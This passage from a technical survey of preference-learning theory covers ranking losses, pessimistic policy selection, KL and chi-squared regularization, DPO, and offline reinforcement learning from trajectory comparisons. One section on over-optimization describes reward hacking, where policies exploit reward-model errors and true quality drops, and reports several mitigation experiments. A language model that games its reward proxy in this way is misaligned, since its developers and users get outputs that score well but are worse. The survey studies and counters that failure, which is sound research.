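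A network can represent only some functions, so its lowest achievable loss may be well above that ideal. *Mind the Gap* examines whether approaching the lowest loss within a restricted class guarantees a ranking error close to the lowest in the class. Its bounds have the form

excess ranking error + gap ≤ Γ(excess loss + gap),

where Γ is an increasing function. Each gap is the lowest expected loss (or ranking error) that one function in the class can achieve over all pairs, minus the average of the lowest values the class could achieve on each pair separately. It is positive when fitting some pairs well means fitting others badly. Both gaps are zero for the class of all functions. The gap for the logistic loss is also zero if Bradley–Terry holds and the true reward is in the class.

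The main result is negative. Suppose the class contains the zero function and can rank any single pair either way, but for every ε there is a pair that no function in the class separates by more than ε. Then for the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, any Γ that works for every data distribution is at least 1 everywhere, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The proof uses a dataset with one such pair, on which everyone prefers the same response. If functions in the class can score the two responses at most 0.01 apart, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.688, and the function that achieves it ranks the pair correctly. A function that gives both responses the same score doesn't rank the pair correctly, but its loss is only slightly higher, at 0.693.

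The example doesn't contradict the classical result. An unrestricted function could reduce the loss to zero, so the excess over the ideal is about 0.69 and the classical bound allows any ranking error. The example also requires people to be unanimous about a pair whose scores the class can barely separate. If Bradley–Terry holds with a reward in the class, a gap of 0.01 means people choose the better response 50.25% of the time, and ranking the pair wrongly lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Under those assumptions, the logistic loss is consistent for ranking.

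The condition on hard-to-separate pairs also excludes any class of networks that can multiply all their scores by an arbitrarily large number. For such networks, *Mind the Gap* shows that driving the logistic loss to zero makes the ranking error zero if the data contain finitely many distinct pairs, preferences are unanimous and free of contradictions, and the network can rank every pair correctly.

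The paper addresses the general case by requiring a margin m. It replaces the loss Φ(u) with Φ(u − m), where u is the winner's score minus the loser's score. The margin adds a gap term to the bound, which can be large when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer a to b, ranking the pair wrongly raises the error rate by 0.4. With the logistic loss and m = 1, the gap term alone is about 0.54, which exceeds 0.4, so the bound guarantees nothing for that pair even with an unrestricted class.

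A margin also distorts the size of the rewards. At 70% agreement, the true reward gap under Bradley–Terry is 0.85, but the shifted logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43. The ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), is lowest at a gap of 1 whether 51% or 99% of people agree. A loss that works for ranking may therefore be unsuitable when an algorithm weighs the reward against a penalty, as in RLHF.

*Mind the Gap* also compares losses for a class whose scores can differ by at most K, when the margin m is larger than K. Even if the class can rank every pair correctly, the extra term is at least Φ(K − m)/Φ(−m). For K = 1 and m = 2, this lower bound is 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for the squared hinge and 0.30 for the cubic hinge. Losses that penalize large mistakes more steeply have better guarantees, though none of these three losses has a strong one.

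In the accompanying experiment on human preference data from Anthropic, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. People often disagree about such comparisons, so the highest figure probably reflects memorized training pairs. Another experiment compared direct preference optimization with a version whose margin grows with the difference in meaning between the responses, using test data from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. The modified version raised accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0% on pairs with clearly different meanings, and from 59% to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth.

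### Optimization, network size and dimension

All these guarantees apply to a network that minimizes, or nearly minimizes, the training loss. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum, and their theorem requires only that the excess loss be as small as the error bound. Wills and colleagues add the excess loss to their bound. Luo and colleagues do not analyze optimization.

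Training can stop well above the minimum loss. In *Mind the Gap*, direct preference optimization on 100 pairs of near-synonymous responses stalled at an average loss of 0.17 over five runs. With the adaptive margin, training separated the same pairs by much larger score gaps and reached a loss of 0.003, so the network could have fit them better.

The theorems also tie the size of the network to the amount of data. For β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, the formulas in Luo and colleagues' theorem give about 289,000 layers, each about a million units wide, and nobody trains networks of that shape. Their simulations used 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096 with 16,384 training comparisons, for which the formulas give 48,384 layers. Suboptimality fell as the networks grew and then rose again, but a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. Moderately sized networks can evidently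 work well on a simple smooth reward, though the theorem doesn't cover them.

Wills and colleagues do not specify the network's size. Their bound distinguishes error caused by a network that is too small, by limited data, and by preferences that no reward function can reproduce. A larger network reduces the first kind of error and may increase the second.

Even with the prescribed network, Luo and colleagues' theorem gives no usable error bar at realistic sample sizes. In the example above, n^(−1/7) is 0.14, but with two actions, the factors for dimension, smoothness and logarithms multiply it by about 20 million. The bound also includes an unspecified constant.

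The dimension d affects the bound most. If d is 4,096, the width of a typical embedding, and β is 2, the squared error shrinks as n^(−1/2050), and halving the bound would take 2^2050 times as much data even with the clearest preferences. Smoothness theory can explain the success of reward models only if the reward is extremely smooth or depends on far fewer dimensions than the embedding has. Zhu and colleagues say the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, but they don't measure its dimension. Luo and colleagues set d to 10 in their simulations.

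## From an estimated reward to a policy: coverage and pessimism

The simplest way to turn a fitted reward into a policy is to pick the response with the highest fitted reward for each prompt. This greedy policy tends to select responses whose fitted reward is too high, and it may select ones that hardly appear in the data.

### One unlucky vote

Zhu and colleagues show how badly this can fail in an example with one prompt, four responses and a linear reward whose true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The fitted rewards below are for large n.

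| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₂ beats a₃ | Fitted reward if a₃ beats a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best response is a₄. It appears in none of the comparisons, but its reward is the second weight, θ₂, which is also the difference in reward between a₁ and a₂. The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ therefore give an accurate estimate of a₄'s reward.

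The first weight, θ₁, is the gap between a₂ and a₃, and its estimate depends on a single vote. The true gap is −1, so a₂ wins that vote with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If it does, a larger θ₁ always makes the data more probable, so the estimate rises as far as the constraints allow. Zhu and colleagues limit the weight vector's norm to 2 and require its entries to sum to zero, which caps θ₁ at about 1.36. The greedy policy then picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. Its expected loss is about 0.27, and further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not reduce it.

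The theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The printed proof covers only n above 500, because it also requires the results of comparing a₁ with a₂ to be close to their true proportions. That requirement is mostly unnecessary, because whenever the fitted θ₁ is positive, a₁ scores above a₄ and a₂ scores above a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ whatever the fitted θ₂ is. After a win for a₂, the constraints can push θ₁ below zero only if a₁ has an extreme run of wins against a₂, such as six out of six. The probability of such a run is at most 2.1% at any n, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

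This is consistent with the estimation theorem for linear rewards, because the error of 2.36 in θ₁ adds only 2.36/√n to the weighted norm, or 0.024 at n = 10,000.

The example depends on a design that changes with n, since the rare pair gets one comparison however large n is. If the pair made up a fixed share of the data, the maximum likelihood estimate would be consistent and the greedy policy would eventually choose a₄. With a share of 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of a₂ with a₃, and the chance of a₂ winning more than half of them is below one in 100,000. The example therefore rules out a guarantee for the greedy policy that depends on n alone and holds for every design. It still matters for language models, which can produce so many responses that some kinds will appear about once in a dataset of any realistic size.

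### Choosing by the worst case

Pessimism means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data still allow. The algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' paper has three steps:

1. Form a confidence set of all weight vectors θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f is the error bound for the maximum likelihood estimate. The true weights lie in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each policy π, find the lowest average of θᵀ(φ(s,π(s)) − v) over the prompts that any θ in the set allows. The reference vector v is a baseline that the analyst chooses.
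3. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Let x_π be the average feature vector of the policy's responses, minus v. Apart from the limit on the length of θ, the lowest value has a closed form:

θ̂ᵀx_π − f·√(x_πᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x_π).

The first term is the policy's fitted value. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy's responses differ from the baseline in directions that few comparisons cover. Because the penalty depends on average features, differences that cancel across prompts do not increase it.

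Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the returned policy is at most

2f·√(x*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x*),

where x* is the x_π of the best policy. The proof splits the suboptimality into three differences:

- The true value of the best policy minus its pessimistic value. This is at most the bound above, because the true weights and the worst-case weights are each within f of θ̂.
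- The pessimistic value of the best policy minus that of the returned policy. This is at most zero, because the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
- The pessimistic value of the returned policy minus its true value. This is also at most zero as long as the confidence set contains the true weights.

The square root in the bound is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover a policy. It involves only the best policy, so the result needs only single-policy coverage. The third step has no equivalent for the greedy policy, because that policy's fitted value may be far too high. A guarantee for the greedy policy needs all-policy coverage, where the data cover every policy the algorithm might select. The pessimistic bound also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the bound still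 compares the pessimistic policy with the best one they do cover.

No method can improve the upper bound's dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues show that for any method, there is a problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ on which the method's policy is suboptimal by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, one response is slightly better or slightly worse than another, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve it. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt, too few to detect a gap smaller than roughly Λ√(d/n). The upper bound also contains 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the reward range, and the lower bound has no matching factor.

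### What the baseline decides

Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the worst case depends on the baseline v. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight. If v = 0, both responses have a component in the unknown direction, so the penalty can be arbitrarily large. Setting v to the features of one response cancels that component.

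In the four-action example, v = 0 gives the same result as taking a₃ as the baseline. The penalty on a₃ is zero, the penalty on a₄ shrinks as 1/√n, and the penalties on a₁ and a₂ never shrink. The algorithm first picks a₃, losing 0.1, and switches to a₄ once there is enough data to establish that θ₂ is positive. With the theoretical value of f, a 5% failure probability and the unspecified constant C set to 1, it switches after about 50 million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The estimate's weighted error shrank and the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor.

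Their rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data, which here is a₂ because it appears in every comparison. The algorithm then picks a₁ or a₂ every time and loses at least 1.0, which is worse than the greedy policy's average. At any confidence level above 73%, the confidence set must be wide enough to contain the true θ₁ even after an unlucky vote, so after either outcome it also includes values of θ₁ that make a₃ and a₄ worse than a₂. The bound still holds because the coefficient for a₄ relative to a₂ is about √n.

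One vote is too little data to determine whether a₂ or a₃ is better, so the choice of baseline determines which one the pessimistic policy selects. With probability 1 − δ, this policy is no worse than the baseline, and it improves on the baseline only where the data support the improvement. A sensible baseline is therefore a policy already known to be acceptable, such as the fine-tuned model that RLHF starts from.

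### Penalizing distance from a reference model

In practice developers don't compute confidence sets for language models. They maximize the KL-regularized objective

J_β(π) = E_π[r(s,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the one from the first training stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes the objective is

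π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp(r(s,a)/β)/Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical rationale for this penalty, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

Wu and colleagues prove that under this objective no further pessimism is necessary. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and inserts the result into the formula above as if it were the truth. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the following number of comparisons is enough to bring J_β within ε of its maximum with probability at least 1 − δ:

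(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C₀·ln(N/δ)/ε.

Here N is the number of candidate rewards, and C₀ measures how well the data cover the reference model, equaling 1 if the data come from that model. (Wu and colleagues define C₀ from the frequencies in the dataset itself, which would make it infinite whenever the reference model can produce a response missing from the data. Defining it from the distribution that generated the data is more useful.) The requirement grows as 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε² for plain expected reward.

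Two properties of the objective make this possible. First, no candidate policy can move far from the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does Z(s). The probability a candidate gives any response therefore differs from the reference model's by a factor of at most e^(1/β). Data that cover the reference model thus also cover every candidate to some extent.

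Second, small reward errors reduce the regularized value very little. The regularized value of a policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*_β), where π*_β is the optimal regularized policy. For a policy computed from a slightly wrong reward, this shortfall is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. For example, suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, β = 1, and the true reward gap is 0.5. The regularized value falls by about 0.0012 if the fitted gap is 0.6, and by about 0.0003 if it is 0.55. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter, so the loss shrinks as 1/n, as squared errors do. Without the KL penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another.

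The four-action example lies outside this theorem. The data never contain a₄, so C₀ is infinite for any reference model that can produce it.

The exponential factor limits how weak the penalty can be. With C₀ = 1, ln(N/δ) = 20 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 240,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 160 trillion at β = 0.1. The guarantee also applies to the regularized value, and the policy that maximizes that value may have a much lower expected reward than the best policy. If the best response has a probability of 1% under the reference model, keeping β·KL for the best policy below 0.1 requires β to be at most about 0.02. The exponential factor then exceeds 10⁴⁰. Wu and colleagues' simulations compare greedy sampling with optimistic methods in online learning, where the algorithm keeps collecting new comparisons, so they don't test the offline theorem.

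### The case for a stronger penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the estimated reward. They judge policies by expected true reward, without subtracting a penalty.

Their measure of coverage uses ratios of probabilities, as much of offline reinforcement learning does. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, introduce coverage in its simplest form as a limit on the largest ratio between the probability of an action under the policy of interest and its probability under the policy that collected the data. Huang and colleagues use an average instead:

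C^π = E_π[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

where π_ref is the model that produced the compared responses. For the reference model itself, C^π is 1. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns probability p has C^π = 1/p.

This quantity limits how far a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let Δ be the reward error, after removing any shift that comparisons can't detect, and let M be its mean square under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

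E_π|Δ| ≤ √(C^π·M).

The right-hand side is at most βC^π + M/(4β) for any β > 0. Subtracting βC^π from a policy's fitted value therefore gives, up to a constant, a lower limit on its true value. Choosing the policy that maximizes this difference is a form of pessimism. Applying the inequality once to the chosen policy and once to any comparison policy π shows that the chosen one is worse by at most 2βC^π + M/(2β). The best β for that comparison reduces this bound to 2√(C^π·M). If M is 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.04 against a policy with C^π = 4, but the bound is uninformative against one with C^π = 10,000.

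Up to scaling and a constant, C^π is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model. KL divergence cannot replace it because KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The following calculations compare the chi-squared and KL penalties on two prompts. On the first, the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, and one is better by 0.5. On the second, the reference model gives one response with probability 0.01%. That response is no better than the rest, but its fitted reward is too high by 1.

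| Penalty | Probability of the better response on the first prompt | Probability of the overrated response on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 99% | 69% |
| KL, β = 1 | 62% | 0.03% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 100% | 0.06% |

With the KL penalty, a β small enough to exploit the well-supported preference also lets the error dominate the policy's behavior on the second prompt, while a β large enough to suppress the error forgoes most of the gain on the first. Huang and colleagues give a similar example in which a KL-based method cannot match the chi-squared penalty for any β. They also show that, with rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while the chi-squared penalty limits this factor to order 1 + R/β.

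The stronger penalty would also suppress the rare response if it really were better. That is hard to avoid with offline data, because a response with probability 0.01% would appear about once in 5,000 comparisons.

The results of Wu and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are compatible. At β = 0.1, Wu and colleagues' theorem allows probabilities to grow by a factor of about 22,000 and requires an enormous dataset to compensate. Huang and colleagues avoid a factor exponential in 1/β, although their bound still contains e^(2R), which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. The best β in their bound depends on the unknown coverage of the policy one hopes to match. Setting β without knowing that coverage replaces √C^π in the bound with C^π. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough if people's choices follow no reward function.

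### Over-optimization in experiments

Reward hacking is also called reward over-optimization. Zhu and colleagues cite an early measurement by Leo Gao and co-workers (2022), in which the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy was optimized.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on a task of summarizing online posts. They trained policies, which were language models with about a billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

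| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model left the policy far worse than at the start. The table gives only the results at the end of each training run, so it doesn't show whether quality rose before it fell.

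The pessimistic reward model comes from PET, a method that adds a stage between reward modelling and policy training. In each step, PET samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy (64 in most of the experiments) and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. It then lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference model, while still requiring the reward model to predict the recorded human choices. Responses that score highly without support from the data lose their advantage. The reference response is the baseline, like v in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm.

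Xu and colleagues prove that picking the best of n samples with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as picking with any other reward in the class, if the data cover the policy that the other reward would produce. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that the training problem is solved exactly. In the experiments, which used n from 16 to 128, samples picked with the pessimistic reward won 36.6% to 39.2% of comparisons, while those picked with the ordinary reward won 28.4% to 34.2%.

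The theorem does not cover the PPO results in the table, and probability ratios cannot explain them either. C^π is always at least e^KL, so the policy with a divergence of 114 has a C^π above 10⁴⁹, which makes Huang and colleagues' bound useless. Yet this policy had the highest win rate. Evidently, a policy can move very far from the reference model in probability while staying where the reward model is accurate. Xu and colleagues' own coverage coefficient allows for this because it measures how much the reward error can grow between the data and the policy instead of comparing probabilities.

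Picking the best of 128 samples multiplies the probability of any response by at most 128, so C^π is at most 128 relative to the model that produces the samples. This limits over-optimization even without a penalty, which may be why the ordinary reward model did no harm there.

The practical gain over standard training was small on this task. PPO with the pessimistic reward and no penalty won 40.8% of comparisons, against 40.2% for ordinary PPO with a penalty. In direct comparisons with six other methods, its win rate ranged from 50.1% to 72.0%. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive continuations of film reviews. There the pessimistic version scored 98.3%, and ordinary PPO with a penalty scored 91.8%. The model that scored the reviews had also supplied the preference labels, so the experimenters could measure the true reward directly.

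### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β·ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β·ln Z(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability. One can therefore write the likelihood of the recorded choices in terms of the policy and maximize it directly. The policy's log-probabilities act as the fitted reward.

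Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. Apart from logarithmic factors, the suboptimality contains a statistical term of order

- Λ_R·√(d_R/n) for RLHF
- Λ_P·d_P/(βn) for DPO

and both methods have a further term of up to β·KL(π_best‖π_ref), because they optimize the regularized value. RLHF can remove the further term in this theory by setting β to zero. DPO cannot, because β is in the denominator of its statistical term. Its best choice is β of order √(d_P/n), which makes the statistical term of order √(d_P/n). The main difference is then the number of features. If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as much data for the same bound. If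 the true reward isn't linear in the features, RLHF's bound gains a constant error that more data cannot remove, whereas Nika and colleagues show that DPO can shrink the corresponding term by reducing β as n grows.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF has the smaller suboptimality when n is below the number of features, as is usual for large language models. The bounds give little support for this, because when n is smaller than both d_R and d_P, both statistical terms exceed 1 (ignoring constants), while the suboptimality itself cannot exceed 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

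Single-policy coverage isn't enough to make either bound small, because the factors Λ_R and Λ_P depend on the direction that the comparisons cover worst, whether or not that direction matters for the best policy. In the four-action example, Λ_R is about √n or larger, so the bound for RLHF doesn't shrink as n grows. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025) likewise bounds the suboptimality of DPO and related methods in terms of the coverage of the data and the curvature of the loss.

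Huang and colleagues build their stronger penalty into DPO by replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). The z term corresponds to the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the substitution for the reward requires. They prove that the resulting method, χPO, needs only single-policy coverage if the policy class contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty and the fitted reward gaps stay bounded. Other researchers have added a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO for the same purpose. Huang and colleagues show that this gives a single-policy guarantee only if the policy class is convex, which is not true of language models.

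Xu and colleagues tested their own implementation of χPO and did not find a clear sign of its theoretical advantage. On summarization, χPO won 39.2% of comparisons with human summaries and DPO won 38.8%. On film reviews, DPO scored 95.0% and χPO scored 92.8%.

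## Learning values from comparisons of whole trajectories

Many tasks take more than one action, such as a robot moving for several seconds or an assistant working through a long conversation. A person then compares two complete runs and picks the better one. If each run has H = 100 steps, one comparison covers 200 actions, and the learner isn't told which of them mattered. It must still learn a policy that chooses well at every step.

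Two algorithms for this problem, FREEHAND and OPAC, have theorems that seem to contradict each other. FREEHAND's theory includes a proof that the data must cover a good policy's whole trajectories, not just each step, while OPAC's guarantee only requires the data to cover each step.

### FREEHAND: planning against the worst plausible reward

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces FREEHAND, which allows the reward to be any function r(τ) of a complete trajectory τ with values between 0 and r_max, even one that isn't a sum of rewards for single steps. For example, a reader may judge a story by whether the ending fits the opening. With such a reward, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so FREEHAND searches over policies that can use the full history.

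The data are n independent pairs, with one trajectory drawn from a distribution μ₀ and the other from μ₁. If the transition probabilities of the environment are known, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a trajectory reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. The slack ζ is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is the bracketing number of the class at scale 1/n. With this slack, the set contains the true reward with high probability.
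3. For each policy, find the kept reward that gives it the lowest expected reward relative to a reference distribution μ_ref. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

This method applies the pessimism of the previous section to trajectories, with μ_ref as the baseline. It isn't limited to linear rewards because it uses the likelihood to define the set of plausible rewards.

If the class contains the true reward r*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the value of the learned policy is below that of a target policy π by at most

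c·C_r·κ·√(log(N/δ)/n).

Here c is an unspecified constant and κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the link function between −r_max and r_max. The coefficient C_r measures coverage. Write Δ(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ) for the error of a candidate reward r. Then C_r is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(E_π[Δ] − E_μref[Δ]) / √(E[(Δ(τ₀) − Δ(τ₁))²]),

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the candidate's error in comparing π with the reference, and the denominator is its typical error on pairs like those in the data. Coverage is good when no candidate can be badly wrong about π while being nearly right about the recorded pairs.

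If the target is the reference distribution, C_r is zero, so here too the learned policy is no worse than its baseline. The paper recommends setting μ_ref to μ₁. With this choice, C_r is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under π to its probability under μ₀. This bound is the worst case, for a class that contains every possible function of the trajectory.

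For the sigmoid, κ grows like e^(r_max). If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, r_max equals H, and the number of comparisons required grows like e^(2H). Comparisons of single actions, the subject of the next section, can avoid this growth.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, FREEHAND also fits a transition model for each step by maximum likelihood, keeps every model that fits nearly as well, and plans against the worst combination of reward and transitions. The bound gains the term

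H·r_max·C_P·√(c·log(H·N_P/δ)/n),

where N_P is the largest bracketing number among the transition classes. The coefficient C_P compares the error of a transition model under the target policy with its error in the data, one step at a time. Learning the dynamics therefore requires only step-wise coverage, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. With r_max = H, the term grows as H².

### Covering steps and covering trajectories

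At each step, a state-action pair has one probability of occurring under π and another of occurring in the data. The step-wise coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all steps, states and actions.

C_tr can be far larger than C. Suppose the policy that collects the data picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first. Half of the data contain the target's action at any given step, so C = 2. The target's full sequence appears in the data with probability 2⁻²⁰, so C_tr is about 1.05 million.

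In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data record the reward at each step, guarantees usually depend on C. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a finite C is not enough when the data are comparisons of trajectories. For any C above 1 and any H of at least 2, there are problems on which every algorithm loses at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), however many comparisons it has.

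The construction for C = 2 needs only one state, two steps and two actions, a and b. Half of the recorded trajectories are "a then b" and half are "b then a". In one version of the problem, each a earns 1 and each b earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 in both versions, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way and the data can't be used to tell the versions apart. The best policy is "a then a" in one version and "b then b" in the other, with a return of 2. Any policy's values in the two versions add up to 2, so in at least one version it falls short of the best return by at least 1. If the data included the reward at each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the version.

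A further lower bound applies when the reward can be any function of the trajectory. For large n, every algorithm then has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times √((C_tr − 1)/n), which matches FREEHAND's dependence on C_tr and n. The paper presents these results as the first proof that offline learning from preferences over trajectories is harder than offline learning from observed rewards.

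### OPAC: learning step rewards and values together

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove a guarantee that depends on C. They assume that the return is a sum of H step rewards, each between 0 and 1. The basic version of their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), uses n trajectories, each with a numerical label Y between 0 and H whose mean is the true return.

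OPAC works in rounds. For the current policy π, it chooses a step reward r and an estimate f of the action values Q. The choice minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- The policy loss is the average over the data of Σ_h [f(s_h,π) − f(s_h,a_h)], where f(s,π) is the mean of f(s,a) over the actions of π. It estimates how much better π is than the policy that collected the data. Minimizing it makes the evaluation pessimistic.
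- The Bellman loss measures whether f is consistent with r. At every step, f(s_h,a_h) should equal r(s_h,a_h) plus the expected value of f(s_{h+1},π) in the next state.
- The reward loss is the average of (Y − Σ_h r(s_h,a_h))².

The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with f and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After K rounds, it returns a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode.

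The Bellman loss needs a correction for chance. Suppose an action earns nothing now and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The correct value is 5, but its squared difference from the observed outcome is always 25. OPAC therefore subtracts the lowest squared error that any function in its class F can achieve against the same outcomes. In this example, the corrected loss for f = 5 is approximately zero.

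The correction works only if F contains the function that predicts the outcomes best. This leads to an assumption called Bellman completeness. For every policy π, every candidate reward r and every f in F, the function

r(s,a) + E[f(s′,π)]

must also belong to F, at least approximately, where s′ is the next state. Completeness is more demanding than realizability, which only requires the class to contain the true function. A larger class is always at least as realizable, but it can be less complete. Adding a function at step 50 means that the class for step 49 must contain the result of applying this formula to it, for every policy and every candidate reward.

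Ren and Xie also assume that the reward class contains the true step rewards and that F can represent the value function of every policy. If these assumptions hold exactly and K is at least n, the suboptimality of OPAC is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

H²·√(C/n),

where C is the step-wise coverage of the best policy. The algorithm doesn't need a transition model, because it uses the next states recorded in the data.

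### Why the two results are compatible

The results disagree because they make different assumptions about how the data were generated. The lower bound allows any distribution over trajectories, whereas Ren and Xie require independent trajectories from one Markov policy, whose choice at each step depends only on the current state. The form of the reward doesn't explain the disagreement. FREEHAND allows rewards that OPAC doesn't, but the example with a and b uses a plain sum of step rewards. The kind of coverage doesn't explain it either, since C is finite in both results.

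No Markov policy could have produced the data in the example. With a single state, such a policy chooses its actions at the two steps independently. If it sometimes picks a and sometimes b at each step, it will sometimes produce "a then a", and comparisons with that trajectory would reveal which action is better.

The proof for OPAC depends on this independence. Let g(s,a) be the error of a candidate reward at one step, G the total error along a trajectory, and μ the policy that collected the data. If μ is Markov, then for any policy π

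(E_π[G] − E_μ[G])² ≤ H·C·Var_μ(G).

The left-hand side is the squared error in the value of π relative to μ. On the right, Var_μ(G) measures how much the error in the return varies across the data, and trajectory labels are enough to make it small.

To prove the inequality, we treat g as a reward and let A_h(s,a) be the advantage at step h of taking action a in state s instead of following μ.

- The difference E_π[G] − E_μ[G] is the sum over steps of the average of A_h under π.
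- Var_μ(G) is at least the sum over steps of the average of A_h² under μ. Each action of μ changes the expected total error by A_h, and these changes are uncorrelated.
- The average of A_h² under π is at most C times its average under μ. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality across the H steps contributes the factor H.

If μ could depend on earlier actions, the expected remaining error would depend on the history as well as the current state and action. Errors at different steps could then cancel in every recorded trajectory. In the example, the difference between the two reward functions sums to 0 along both recorded sequences but to 2 along "a then a".

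The same inequality improves the guarantee for FREEHAND. Suppose rewards are sums over steps, and one Markov policy produced both trajectories in each pair and also serves as the reference. Then C_r is at most √(HC/2). In the 20-step example, this bound is about 4.5, compared with 1,024 for √C_tr. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of C_r, so the coverage factor falls from about a million to 20.

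| Return | Source of the trajectories | Does finite step-wise coverage suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | One Markov policy | Yes, by Ren and Xie's theorem |
| Sum of step rewards | Any distribution over trajectories | No, even with unlimited data |
| 1 if every step succeeds, otherwise 0 | One Markov policy | Not at a practical scale: up to about 2^H trajectories |

The Markov condition excludes some ordinary datasets. If one policy always plays "a then b" and another always plays "b then a", each policy is Markov, but pooling their trajectories recreates the example.

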